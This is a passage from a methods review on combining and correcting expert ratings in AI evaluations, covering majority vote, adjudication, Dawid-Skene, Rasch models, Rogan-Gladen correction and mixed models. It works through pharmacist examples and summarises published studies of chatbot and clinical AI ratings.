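| Unsafe if at least two say so | 16 | 8% |
| Unsafe if anyone says so | 30 | 15% |
| Mean of all the marks | no single list | 6.5% |

The *mean* gives every pharmacist equal weight. For a yes/no field it is the share of "unsafe" marks, so 6.5% is the rate that one of the five, picked at random, would report on average. On a scale of 1 to 5, taking the mean also treats the steps as equal in size. The *median*, the middle value, depends only on their order, but extreme scores don't affect it. The median of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 is 5, despite the 1.

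*Majority vote* assumes that each expert is more likely to be right than wrong. If three pharmacists each notice 80% of errors of some kind, independently of one another, the majority will notice about 90%. But if the errors are subtle and each pharmacist notices only 30%, the majority will notice about 22%, fewer than one pharmacist would notice alone.

Counting an answer as unsafe if any rater flags it is reasonable only when false alarms are rare or do little harm. If each pharmacist independently flags 3% of safe answers by mistake, a panel of five will flag about 14% of them. The measured unsafe rate therefore rises with the size of the panel, and rates from studies with different panel sizes can't be compared.

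Subtle errors seem to be common in chatbot answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section. Of 1,741 sections that made a claim, the raters unanimously found an error in only six. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which had drawn conflicting judgments from the raters or from a language model. They found errors in about 84% of the sections they reviewed. Measured against labels that included these expert reviews, a single first-round rater was right 87% of the time when flagging an error but caught only 21% of the errors.

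The 21% probably understates the raters' skill. The experts saw comments pointing to possible errors, and they sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations as errors, which the first raters weren't told to look for. Still, if most flags are right and most errors go unnoticed, a flag from only one rater is worth checking, but a majority vote would discard it.

### Discussion and adjudication

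*Adjudication* means settling disputed ratings in a second step, either by discussion or by a decision from one senior expert. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found both methods, as well as majority votes, among 167 datasets used to test software that reads eye images. Of these datasets, 17% had only one grader, and the number of graders was unclear for about a third.

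A senior adjudicator's errors become errors in the reference labels, so the rules for adjudication should be written down. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled every question on which two annotators differed, and sorted the disagreements by whether they would have affected a clinical decision. Questions were dropped if both annotators or the haematologist declined to answer. This is reasonable, but the remaining questions are probably easier than the original set.

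Discussion works well if the expert who noticed something can point it out to the others. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye damage, first alone and then together wherever they differed. Individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of the cases that the final grades put at moderate or worse, and a majority vote of the three had caught 88%. Discussion raised the severity grade more often than it lowered it. It is easier to point to a danger than to prove that none exists, so discussion might also raise the share of outputs that pharmacists rate unsafe.

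The final grades came from the same three specialists, so nothing outside the panel confirms that they were right. Some of the changes also came from agreeing on more exact definitions. But the choice between agreed and majority grades affected what the researchers could learn about their software. When they gave it sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades, but by less than 1% against the majority grades.

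Discussion can also produce almost the same scores as taking the median. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of advice about bacterial vaginosis, 1,218 of 1,220 adjudicated scores equalled the median of the five original ratings. Either the raters had little disagreement to settle or the panel adopted the median.

Most adjudicators see only the disputed outputs, so an error that every rater missed stays in the data. Cecil and Freedman partly avoided this by adding 389 sections that only a language model had flagged. A random sample of undisputed outputs would also help, because it would show how often adjudicators find errors in outputs that nobody had questioned.

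Whatever the method, agreement has to be calculated from the ratings made before discussion. If Pharmacists 1 and 2 discuss their 14 disputed answers and settle all of them, kappa rises from 0.42 to 1, but the new value doesn't measure how often two pharmacists agree when they work alone, which readers need to know to judge one pharmacist's ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used on the ratings after discussion either, because it assumes independent errors. To measure the reliability of the agreed labels, a second panel would have to rate and discuss the same answers without any contact with the first.

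In their study of mouth ulcers, Wang and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.855 for safety ratings made before the discussion, then used the consensus to classify 16 of 150 answers as potentially unsafe. By contrast, *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* reports a kappa of 0.91 for pairs of eye doctors after eight consensus meetings. That figure may accurately describe how well those doctors agreed by then, but a new pair could agree much less.

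### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. It uses patient records as its example.

For a yes/no safety field, the model has three kinds of unknowns:

- the share of answers that are really unsafe, π
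- each pharmacist's *sensitivity*, the chance of flagging an unsafe answer
- each pharmacist's *specificity*, the chance of clearing a safe one.

Suppose first that these are known. Seven percent of answers are unsafe. Pharmacist 6 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, while Pharmacists 7 and 8 each have 0.6 and 0.95. Only Pharmacist 6 flags a certain answer. If the answer is unsafe, the probability of these three marks is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If it is safe, the probability is 0.03 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.027. Bayes' rule then gives

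chance that it is unsafe = (0.07 × 0.128) ÷ (0.07 × 0.128 + 0.93 × 0.027) = 0.26.

The same calculation for every combination of marks gives:

| Who flags the answer | Answers per 1,000 | Chance that it is unsafe | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 816 | 0.3% | safe |
| Only Pharmacist 7 or only Pharmacist 8 | 92 | 7% | safe |
| Only Pharmacist 6 | 34 | 26% | safe |
| Pharmacists 7 and 8 | 7 | 69% | unsafe |
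| Pharmacist 6 and one other | 30 | 91% | unsafe |
| All three | 20 | 99.7% | unsafe |

Labelling an answer unsafe when the model puts the chance above 50% gives the same labels here as a majority vote. The model is useful because its probabilities also allow other cut-offs. If a developer thinks that missing a dangerous answer is five times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the sensible cut-off is 1 in 6, or 17%. The developer should then withhold the 34 answers that only Pharmacist 6 flagged, but not the 92 that only one of the others flagged. The probabilities also average 7%, the correct unsafe rate, whereas majority vote gives 5.7% and counting every flagged answer as unsafe gives 18.4%.

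In practice the error rates are unknown, and the model estimates them together with the labels. The procedure alternates between two calculations, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a free software version, also sets out:

1. Give each answer a provisional chance of being unsafe, such as the share of pharmacists who flagged it.
2. Treat those chances as correct and estimate the error rates. Pharmacist 6's sensitivity is the sum of the chances for the answers that Pharmacist 6 flagged, divided by the sum for all answers. The average chance is the new estimate of π.
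3. Use the new error rates to recalculate the chance for each answer, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The model needs at least three raters. Two pharmacists can mark an answer in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns. With three pharmacists there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but not to test the model's assumptions. The calculation also doesn't identify which of the two groups is the unsafe one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the labelling that agrees better with the majority.

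Rare categories also make sensitivity estimates imprecise. If 14 of 200 answers are unsafe, each estimate rests on about 14 answers. Even if the analyst knew which 14 were unsafe, an estimated sensitivity of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.11.

A scale of 1 to 5 is harder still, because there are then 20 error probabilities to estimate for each rater. The model also sorts outputs into separate classes, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that this makes it the wrong model if quality varies continuously.

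### When raters share the same mistake

The multiplication in the worked example assumes that the pharmacists make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose instead that Pharmacists 7 and 8 learned the job together and always give the same mark, though each still has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The model can fit two raters who never disagree only by treating both as perfect, so it estimates their sensitivity and specificity at 100%. Pharmacist 6, the best rater of the three, then appears to be the worst, because the model compares that pharmacist's marks with those of the other two and estimates a sensitivity of 40% when the true value is 80%.

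Real raters rarely copy each other so completely, but partial overlap shifts the estimates in the same direction. Raters can overlap even without shared training. If some dangers are obvious and others are subtle, all the pharmacists will catch the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the same problem in medical testing, where a severe illness can be easier for every test to detect. Ignoring this dependence can bias the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

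Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes among nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes to which *k* correlated votes are equivalent is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

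Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model got 70.7% of the labels right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the vote (89.5% compared with 88.7%).

Kohli estimates that human panels are worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of language models. But that estimate comes from labels drawn at random from a large pool of people. Five pharmacists from one hospital, using the same reference sheet, could be worth a number of independent votes much closer to that of a language model panel.

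Statisticians have developed versions of the model that allow for dependent errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues test one approach for cases where nobody knows which errors are linked in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does something similar for automated judges. But researchers often can't tell whether the dependence exists, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023). Three pharmacists' marks don't contain enough information to reveal it. Checking 30 or 40 answers against the official product information, including some that everyone marked safe, would be more convincing than a more elaborate model.

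### The many-facet Rasch model

For ratings on a scale, the *many-facet Rasch model* separates the quality of an output from the strictness of its raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(*P*ₙᵢⱼₖ ÷ *P*ₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ.

The left side compares two neighbouring values. *P*ₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives output *n* the value *k* on field *i*, and the other *P* is the probability of the value just below. On the right side:

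- θₙ is the quality of the output, which is what the analyst wants to know.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the field. It is high if even good outputs tend to score badly on it.
- ρⱼ is the rater's strictness.
- τⱼₖ is the *threshold* for value *k*, which measures how reluctant this rater is to move up from *k* − 1 to *k*. A rater who avoids 1s and 5s has unusual thresholds at the ends of the scale.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the accuracy field has a difficulty of 0.2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.3. For a strict pharmacist with ρ = 0.5, the right side is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.5. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are then e^0.5 = 1.65, so if the pharmacist gives one of these two scores, there is a 62% chance that it is a 4. For a lenient pharmacist with ρ = −0.5, the chance is 82%. This correction can't produce scores outside the scale, whereas adding a point to every score from a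 strict rater would turn a 5 into a 6.

The model needs overlapping assignments and makes strong assumptions about raters. Mignemi and colleagues point out that the standard version treats all raters as equally consistent. It also treats each rater as equally strict in every field, which would be wrong for the psychiatrist who was the strictest of three on boundaries but the most lenient on harm. Extended versions let strictness vary by field or by output, but they need more ratings.

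### A changed ranking of 19 systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to summaries of news articles from an OpenAI study. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 AI systems, human writers, and a rule that copied each article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings on four fields, each scored from 1 to 7. Agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50.

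The model T5 ranked first among the AI systems by raw average. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human writers. The paper concludes that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

The analysis doesn't support that ranking, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system. A Rasch scale has no natural zero. Adding one point to the quality of every output and to the strictness of every rater doesn't change the predictions, so the software has to fix the zero by convention, such as by setting the raters' average strictness to 0. If it does this separately for each system, the zeros can differ between systems.

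Suppose that systems A and B both have a quality of 2 on a common scale. A's raters have strictness 0 and 1, and B's have 1 and 2. Setting each pair's average strictness to zero lowers the strictness and quality values by 0.5 for A and by 1.5 for B. A now has a quality of 1.5 and B has 0.5, so the adjustment has not removed the effect of the difference in strictness between the two pairs of raters.

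The zeros would be about the same if the same raters had scored every system equally often, which may be nearly true here because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. In that case, strict raters would have lowered every system's raw average by about the same amount, so strictness could explain little of the change in ranking. The change might instead come from the many scores of 7, because the model turns small differences near the top of a scale into large ones, or from thresholds estimated from only a few ratings.

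A sounder method would be to fit one model to all the summaries and then average the estimated quality for each system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with an extra term for the system but could not estimate that term's values. This is likely because each summary belongs to only one system, so the system's effect can't be separated from the quality of its summaries. Leaving out the extra term might solve the problem. They call their results a proof of concept. The paper is a good guide to spotting unusual raters, such as one who kept to the middle of the scale.

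The number of systems also matters when a model of this family treats them as the test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*) ran simulations based on six AI benchmarks and found that the faster ways of fitting such models could give unreliable rankings when there were few systems or their abilities were unevenly spread.

### Poor fit as evidence about the construct

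If ratings don't fit a statistical model, most analysts look for a more flexible one. *Rating the Raters* argues for keeping the model instead and treating a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the questions, the raters or the construct itself.

In the paper, nine language models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The thresholds between adjacent answers should rise along the scale, so that a comment must be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, which means that at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment is. The raters are therefore not using five distinct levels, and the remedy is to merge some of them. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758, so a researcher who looked only at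 agreement would have missed the problem.

*Rating the Raters* also compared a scale based on human ratings with one based on the language models' ratings. Because the two came from separate fits, the researchers first shifted one scale so that a shared question had the same difficulty on both. Ranking the 19 summary systems required a step like this first.

In the pharmacist example, an answer would fit the model badly if strict pharmacists gave it a 5 for accuracy and lenient ones gave it a 2. Perhaps the strict pharmacists care most about false statements and the lenient ones about omissions. The accuracy field covers both, so no single θ could then describe the answer. A flexible model with an extra term for each pair of pharmacist and answer would fit these scores better, but it would also hide the fault in the rubric. If the scores fit badly only because a pharmacist got tired, the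 field doesn't need rewriting. The written reasons for the worst-fitting scores should show which explanation is right.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Every method so far produces one value per output. The alternative is to keep all the ratings and treat their spread as part of the result. A majority vote gives the same label to an answer that three of five pharmacists mark unsafe and to one that all five mark unsafe, even though the pharmacists disagree about the first.

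*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single value for some cases and the distribution of ratings for others. Five emergency physicians judged how urgently each of 667 patients needed care, on four levels from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They could also choose a value between two neighbouring levels. The benchmark uses the median as the reference label where the physicians broadly agreed, and keeps the distribution in the other 217 cases, about a third. In those cases, a language model's answer that matches two of the five physicians' ratings is not simply marked wrong. None of the 12 models tested came close to matching the physicians' distributions, and most models' answers varied less than the physicians' did.

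Alpha was 0.863 for the cases with a single label and 0.041 for the rest. Linzmayer and colleagues sorted the cases by how much the physicians agreed, so readers can learn little about the physicians from these figures.

One argument against keeping the distribution is that five ratings are too few to estimate it well. If two of five pharmacists mark an answer unsafe, the share among all similar pharmacists could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The spread also mixes real differences of opinion with accidental errors.

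The other, practical argument is that a developer must either release an answer or withhold it, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for the share of raters who object. Guerdan and colleagues describe that cut-off as a matter of policy. A toxicity dataset they use counts a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would call it toxic, but that threshold can't be derived from the ratings. A cut-off of one in five may be more sensible for a chatbot that advises on medicines.

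The cut-off can favour one system over another, so it is best to choose it openly, before seeing which system it favours. The ratings behind it are still worth keeping, because a children's hospital and a general health website could then apply different cut-offs to the same table. If the table held only majority labels, the hospital could not identify the 20 answers that one or two of the five pharmacists considered unsafe.

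## Using expert ratings as the outcome

When a study compares two systems by their expert ratings, errors in the ratings can hide a real difference between the systems or create a false one. The effect of these errors depends on whether raters use a scale or a yes/no mark, and on whether they make the same errors with both systems.

### Random error on a scale

Suppose one pharmacist scores 100 answers from each system for accuracy, and system A's answers deserve 0.3 points more on average. Random errors in the scores don't bias the measured difference, so it would still average 0.3 points if the researcher repeated the study many times.

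Rating error still makes any single study less precise. In the earlier accuracy example, the variance was 0.30 between answers and 0.60 for the residual. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.13 points, compared with √(2 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.08 for error-free scores. The 95% interval around a difference of 0.3 widens from 0.15–0.45 to 0.04–0.56.

This result applies only to the difference in points. Many papers divide that difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get a standardised effect size, which random error shrinks, here from 0.55 to 0.32. Errors also can't be fully random at the ends of a scale. A mistake can only lower the score of an answer that deserves a 5, so if most of A's answers deserve a 5 and most of B's a 4, careless scoring will lower A's average more than B's.

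### Random error in a yes/no mark

With a yes/no field, even errors that are the same for both systems shrink the difference. Suppose 10% of A's answers and 5% of B's are truly unsafe. The pharmacists have a sensitivity of 0.70, so they flag 70% of unsafe answers, and a specificity of 0.95, so they wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. In a large sample, they would produce these rates:

| | System A | System B | Difference | Ratio |
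|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 7% | 3.5% | 3.5 points | 2.0 |
| Safe but flagged | 4.5% | 4.75% | −0.25 points | 0.95 |
| All flagged answers | 11.5% | 8.25% | 3.25 points | 1.4 |

The observed difference is always the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.65 here. The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.4 only because the false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates. Missing 30% of the unsafe answers doesn't change the ratio, because both systems lose the same share. When unsafe answers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can move the ratio most of the way to 1.

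The smaller difference is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the systems at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 430 answers per system with error-free marks, but about 1,320 with these pharmacists' marks.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, start from the fact that the observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

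observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For system A, this is (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 10%, and for B it is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 5%. The formula fails for raters who flag safe and unsafe answers equally often, because the denominator is then zero. The colleague who marked every answer safe without reading it is one such rater, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

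The correction removes bias but doesn't strengthen the evidence that the systems differ. With 1,000 answers per system, the uncorrected difference is 3.25 points with a standard error of 1.33, and the corrected difference is 5 points with a standard error of 2.05, so both are 2.4 standard errors from zero.

### When sensitivity and specificity are estimates

Researchers usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation sample*, a set of outputs they have also labeled by a more accurate method. For the pharmacists' ratings, this could be a line-by-line check against the official product information. Suppose the pharmacists flagged 28 of the 40 answers that were unsafe according to this check and cleared 95 of the 100 that were safe. The estimated sensitivity is again 0.70 and the estimated specificity 0.95, but another validation sample would give slightly different estimates.

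Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that allows for this. With *p*\* as the observed rate, *p* as the corrected rate, *n* as the number of rated answers, and *m* and *r* as the numbers of unsafe and safe answers in the validation sample, it is

variance of *p* = [*p*\*(1 − *p*\*) ÷ *n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ *m* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ *r*] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)².

Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. For system A's corrected rate of 10%, the standard errors are:

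| Answers rated | Se and Sp known exactly | Se and Sp estimated from 40 and 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.6 points |

With 1,000 answers, about 80% of the variance comes from the validation sample, and most of that comes from the 100 safe answers. So checking more safe answers would improve the estimate more than rating more answers from system A.

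Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

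Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known. That is a fair criticism of how people often use it, but Rogan and Gladen also gave the longer variance formula. Izbicki and colleagues also object that the corrected rate is often negative, which happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. If the pharmacists flag only 4 of 100 answers from system B, the corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = −1.5%. Chance alone would produce four or fewer flags in about 8% of such samples.

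*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods on about a million simulated datasets. The traditional 95% intervals contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Intervals from a Bayesian method, which considers only rates between 0 and 100%, and from a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel contained it about as often as they should.

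None of these methods helps if the validation sample doesn't resemble the main data. A researcher who plants obvious errors in the validation answers will overestimate sensitivity. With 0.90 in place of 0.70, the corrected rates would be 7.6% and 3.8%, both too low, though their ratio would still be 2.0. A wrong value for specificity does more damage to the comparison:

| Specificity used in the correction | System A | System B | Ratio |
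|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 3.6 |
| 0.95 (correct) | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 0.97 | 12.7% | 7.8% | 1.6 |

An analyst without a good validation sample can publish a table like this one to show readers how much the result depends on the assumption.

### Raters who treat the systems differently

*Differential error* is rating error whose size or direction depends on another variable in the analysis, such as the system. Suppose 5% of the answers from each system are unsafe, and the pharmacists flag 70% of those from either one. They clear 95% of B's safe answers but only 90% of A's. The observed rates are then

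system A: 0.70 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13%

system B: 0.70 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.25%.

System A looks much more dangerous, although the systems are equally safe. Perhaps A writes very short answers, and the pharmacists suspect that the omissions are dangerous. They may also recognise A's style and distrust it, even when the system's name is hidden.

Rating more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong difference. High agreement among the pharmacists wouldn't rule out this error, because they may all share the habit. The Rogan-Gladen correction increases the error if the analyst uses B's specificity for both systems, since A's corrected rate becomes (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = 12.3%. With the right specificity for each system, both corrected rates are 5%.

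Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group unless there is reason to think they are equal. This requires a large validation sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that specificity is 0.90 for one system and 0.95 for the other, a researcher would need to check about 430 safe answers from each. A smaller experiment can test a suspected cause of a difference, such as style. The researcher can rewrite some of B's safe answers in A's style without changing the advice, and have different pharmacists rate the two versions.

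### A model for the individual ratings

When several experts rate each answer, the analysis has to allow for the fact that some ratings belong together. A *mixed model* does this by adding a term for the system to the sum that earlier split the variation in scores:

score = overall average + effect of the system + effect of the answer + effect of the rater + residual.

The effect of the system is a single number, the difference the analyst wants to know. The model treats the answers and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. Three or four raters are too few to estimate the variation among raters, so it is safer to give each one a fixed value and say that the result applies only to those raters. If some raters may be stricter with one system than with the other, the model also needs a term for each combination of rater and system.

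For a yes/no field, the same sum predicts the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". For a scale such as 1 to 5, an *ordinal model* avoids assuming that the steps are equal. The common version, the *proportional-odds model*, assumes that switching from system B to system A multiplies the odds of scoring at or above each value by the same number, the odds ratio. Suppose a pharmacist gives B's answers at least a 3 in 80% of cases (odds of 4) and at least a 4 in 40% (odds of 0.67). If the odds ratio is 1.7, the odds for A are 6.8 and 1.13, so A's answers get at least a 3 in 87% of cases and at least a 4 in 53%.

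Counting every rating as independent makes intervals too narrow for yes/no marks, just as it did for the accuracy scores. Suppose five pharmacists mark 100 answers from each system as safe or unsafe, which gives 500 marks per system. If their agreement is the Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 from the earlier example, the 500 marks contain about as much information as

500 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.47) = 174

independent ones. The correct standard error is 1.7 times the one that the analyst calculates. For two equally safe systems, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 25% of the time. When every expert rates every answer, a simple remedy is to average the marks for each answer and compare the 100 averages from A with the 100 from B.

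If one pharmacist rates all of A's answers and another rates all of B's, the model can't separate the difference between the systems from the difference in the pharmacists' strictness. The software must drop either the rater term or the system term, or rely on an assumption about how much raters vary. An analyst who leaves out the rater term will get a result without any warning. Adding more pharmacists reduces the problem only slowly. In the accuracy example, strictness had a variance of 0.10, so if three pharmacists rate A and three others rate B, strictness alone gives the difference a standard error of √(0.10 ÷ 3 + 0.10 ÷ 3) = 0.26 points, however many answers they rate.

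### Fifteen language models and a user with delusions

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, labelled as one per day. The imaginary user starts out stressed and worried about online tracking and ends up convinced that the AI is an ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students rated each of the 449 replies. There would have been 450, but Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day.

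The main field was the *recognition stage*, which ran from 1 (the model treats the messages as questions about technology) to 4 (it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem). The researchers also used each student's ratings to find the day a model first reached stage 3 and the day it settled at stage 4.

| What the students' ratings measured | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|
| Day the model settled at stage 4 | 0.92 |
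| Day the model first reached stage 3 | 0.84 |
| Recognition stage of each reply | 0.82 |
| Factual education about technology | 0.62 |
| Recommendations | 0.59 |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.51 |
| Emotional support | 0.37 |
| Confidence of the model's claims | 0.33 |
| Education about mental health | 0.28 |

The timings are reliable because the students disagreed less about when a model changed its approach than about single days. But the two ICCs were calculated from only 15 models, which ranged from recognising the problem on day 3 to never recognising it. The typical spread between the students' timings was three days, so the timings can separate Claude Opus 4.5 (day 5) from GPT-4o (day 22), but not GPT-4o from Claude Opus 4 (day 24).

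Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four models that never left stage 1, even though the students agreed about these models more than about any others. This happened because the ratings of these models barely varied.

One student gave higher stages on average (2.47) than the other three (2.09 to 2.21), so the researchers used the median of the four ratings to limit this student's influence. The students also answered yes or no to whether the model told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Their rates of "yes" ranged from 6% to 38%. Some had counted any advice to see a professional. Taking the median couldn't fix this, so one person coded the replies again under two stricter definitions, and a second coder checked 43 of them.

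The two coders agreed well, but in all nine of their disagreements only the first coder marked "yes". Sterna and colleagues say that their counts may be slight overestimates. The overestimate may be more than slight for advice to seek professional help, where the second coder confirmed 17 of the first coder's 24 "yes" marks. If the second coder was right and those replies were typical, the published count of 118 days would fall to about 84. The count for advice to stop using the chatbot would fall less, from 93 to about 83.

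Sterna and colleagues used the 15 models as the units of analysis rather than the 449 replies, because each model had one conversation and every reply in it depended on the earlier ones. The three Claude 4.5 models were the first to reach stage 3. There are 455 ways to pick three models out of 15, and only one of them picks the three earliest, so the *p*-value is 1 ÷ 455 = 0.0022, the smallest the test can give. The *p*-value doesn't show how much a model's timing would change in a second conversation. Measuring that would require running the script several times with each model.

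### Experts on prescriptions by AI and by doctors

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 60 real outpatient cases to 16 language models. Sixty physicians each diagnosed six of the cases, so every case also had six physician reports. Five senior specialists scored the reports on nine fields without knowing who had written them. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.67 points higher than the physicians on a five-point scale.

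The specialists' ratings were more reliable for AI reports than for doctors' reports on most fields. These figures are for the average of all five specialists:

| Field | ICC, AI reports | ICC, doctors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.957 | 0.824 |
| Treatment principle | 0.922 | 0.712 |
| Prescription | 0.903 | 0.668 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| Instructions for use | 0.645 | 0.643 |

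For prescriptions, the ICC for a single specialist is about 0.65 for the AI reports and 0.29 for the doctors'. The AI reports differed far more in quality, which raises an ICC by itself, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are easier to judge. One weak model, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis. If rating error were equal for both groups, the gap on prescriptions would appear if the quality of the AI prescriptions had 4.6 times the variance of the doctors'. Recalculating the ICC without the three weakest models would test this explanation, as would comparing the typical rating error in points between the two groups.

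If the specialists did make larger random errors with the doctors' reports, the difference in average scores would be less precise but still unbiased. A shared preference for one style would be more serious because it would bias the difference. The AI models tended to prescribe more ingredients and higher total doses than the doctors, and many added explanations that doctors leave out of their notes. Specialists who reward thoroughness would score such reports higher even if the treatment were no better. The explanations could also have revealed which reports came from AI.

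Xie and colleagues checked their main results with a mixed model that, as described, had a term for the case but none for the specialist. Differences in general strictness have little effect on the comparison, because all five specialists scored both kinds of report. The omission would matter if one or two specialists particularly liked the AI reports. The researchers could check this by reporting the difference in scores between the two kinds of report for each specialist.

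### Errors in Kenyan clinics

Experts can also rate the work of people who use AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of possible mistakes. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

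A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits on four fields, each from 1 to 5, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians rated the records.

| Field | Fewer errors with AI (95% interval) | Scores within one point | Fleiss' kappa for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 78% | 0.26 |
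| Tests ordered | 10% (1% to 19%) | 66% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 69% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 67% | 0.22 |

These kappas are low, even though the physicians had training, worked examples and regular sessions for questions. If their errors were random and equally common in both groups, the true effect would be larger than the published one. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a difference of about 7 points. When two raters make errors independently and at the same rates,

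kappa = (Se + Sp − 1)² × true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ (observed rate × (1 − observed rate)).

A kappa of 0.22 then means that Se + Sp − 1 is at least 0.47, so the true difference could be as large as 7 ÷ 0.47, or about 15 points. This calculation assumes that each visit either contains a treatment error or doesn't. The physicians came from many countries, and some of their disagreement may reflect different standards of care.

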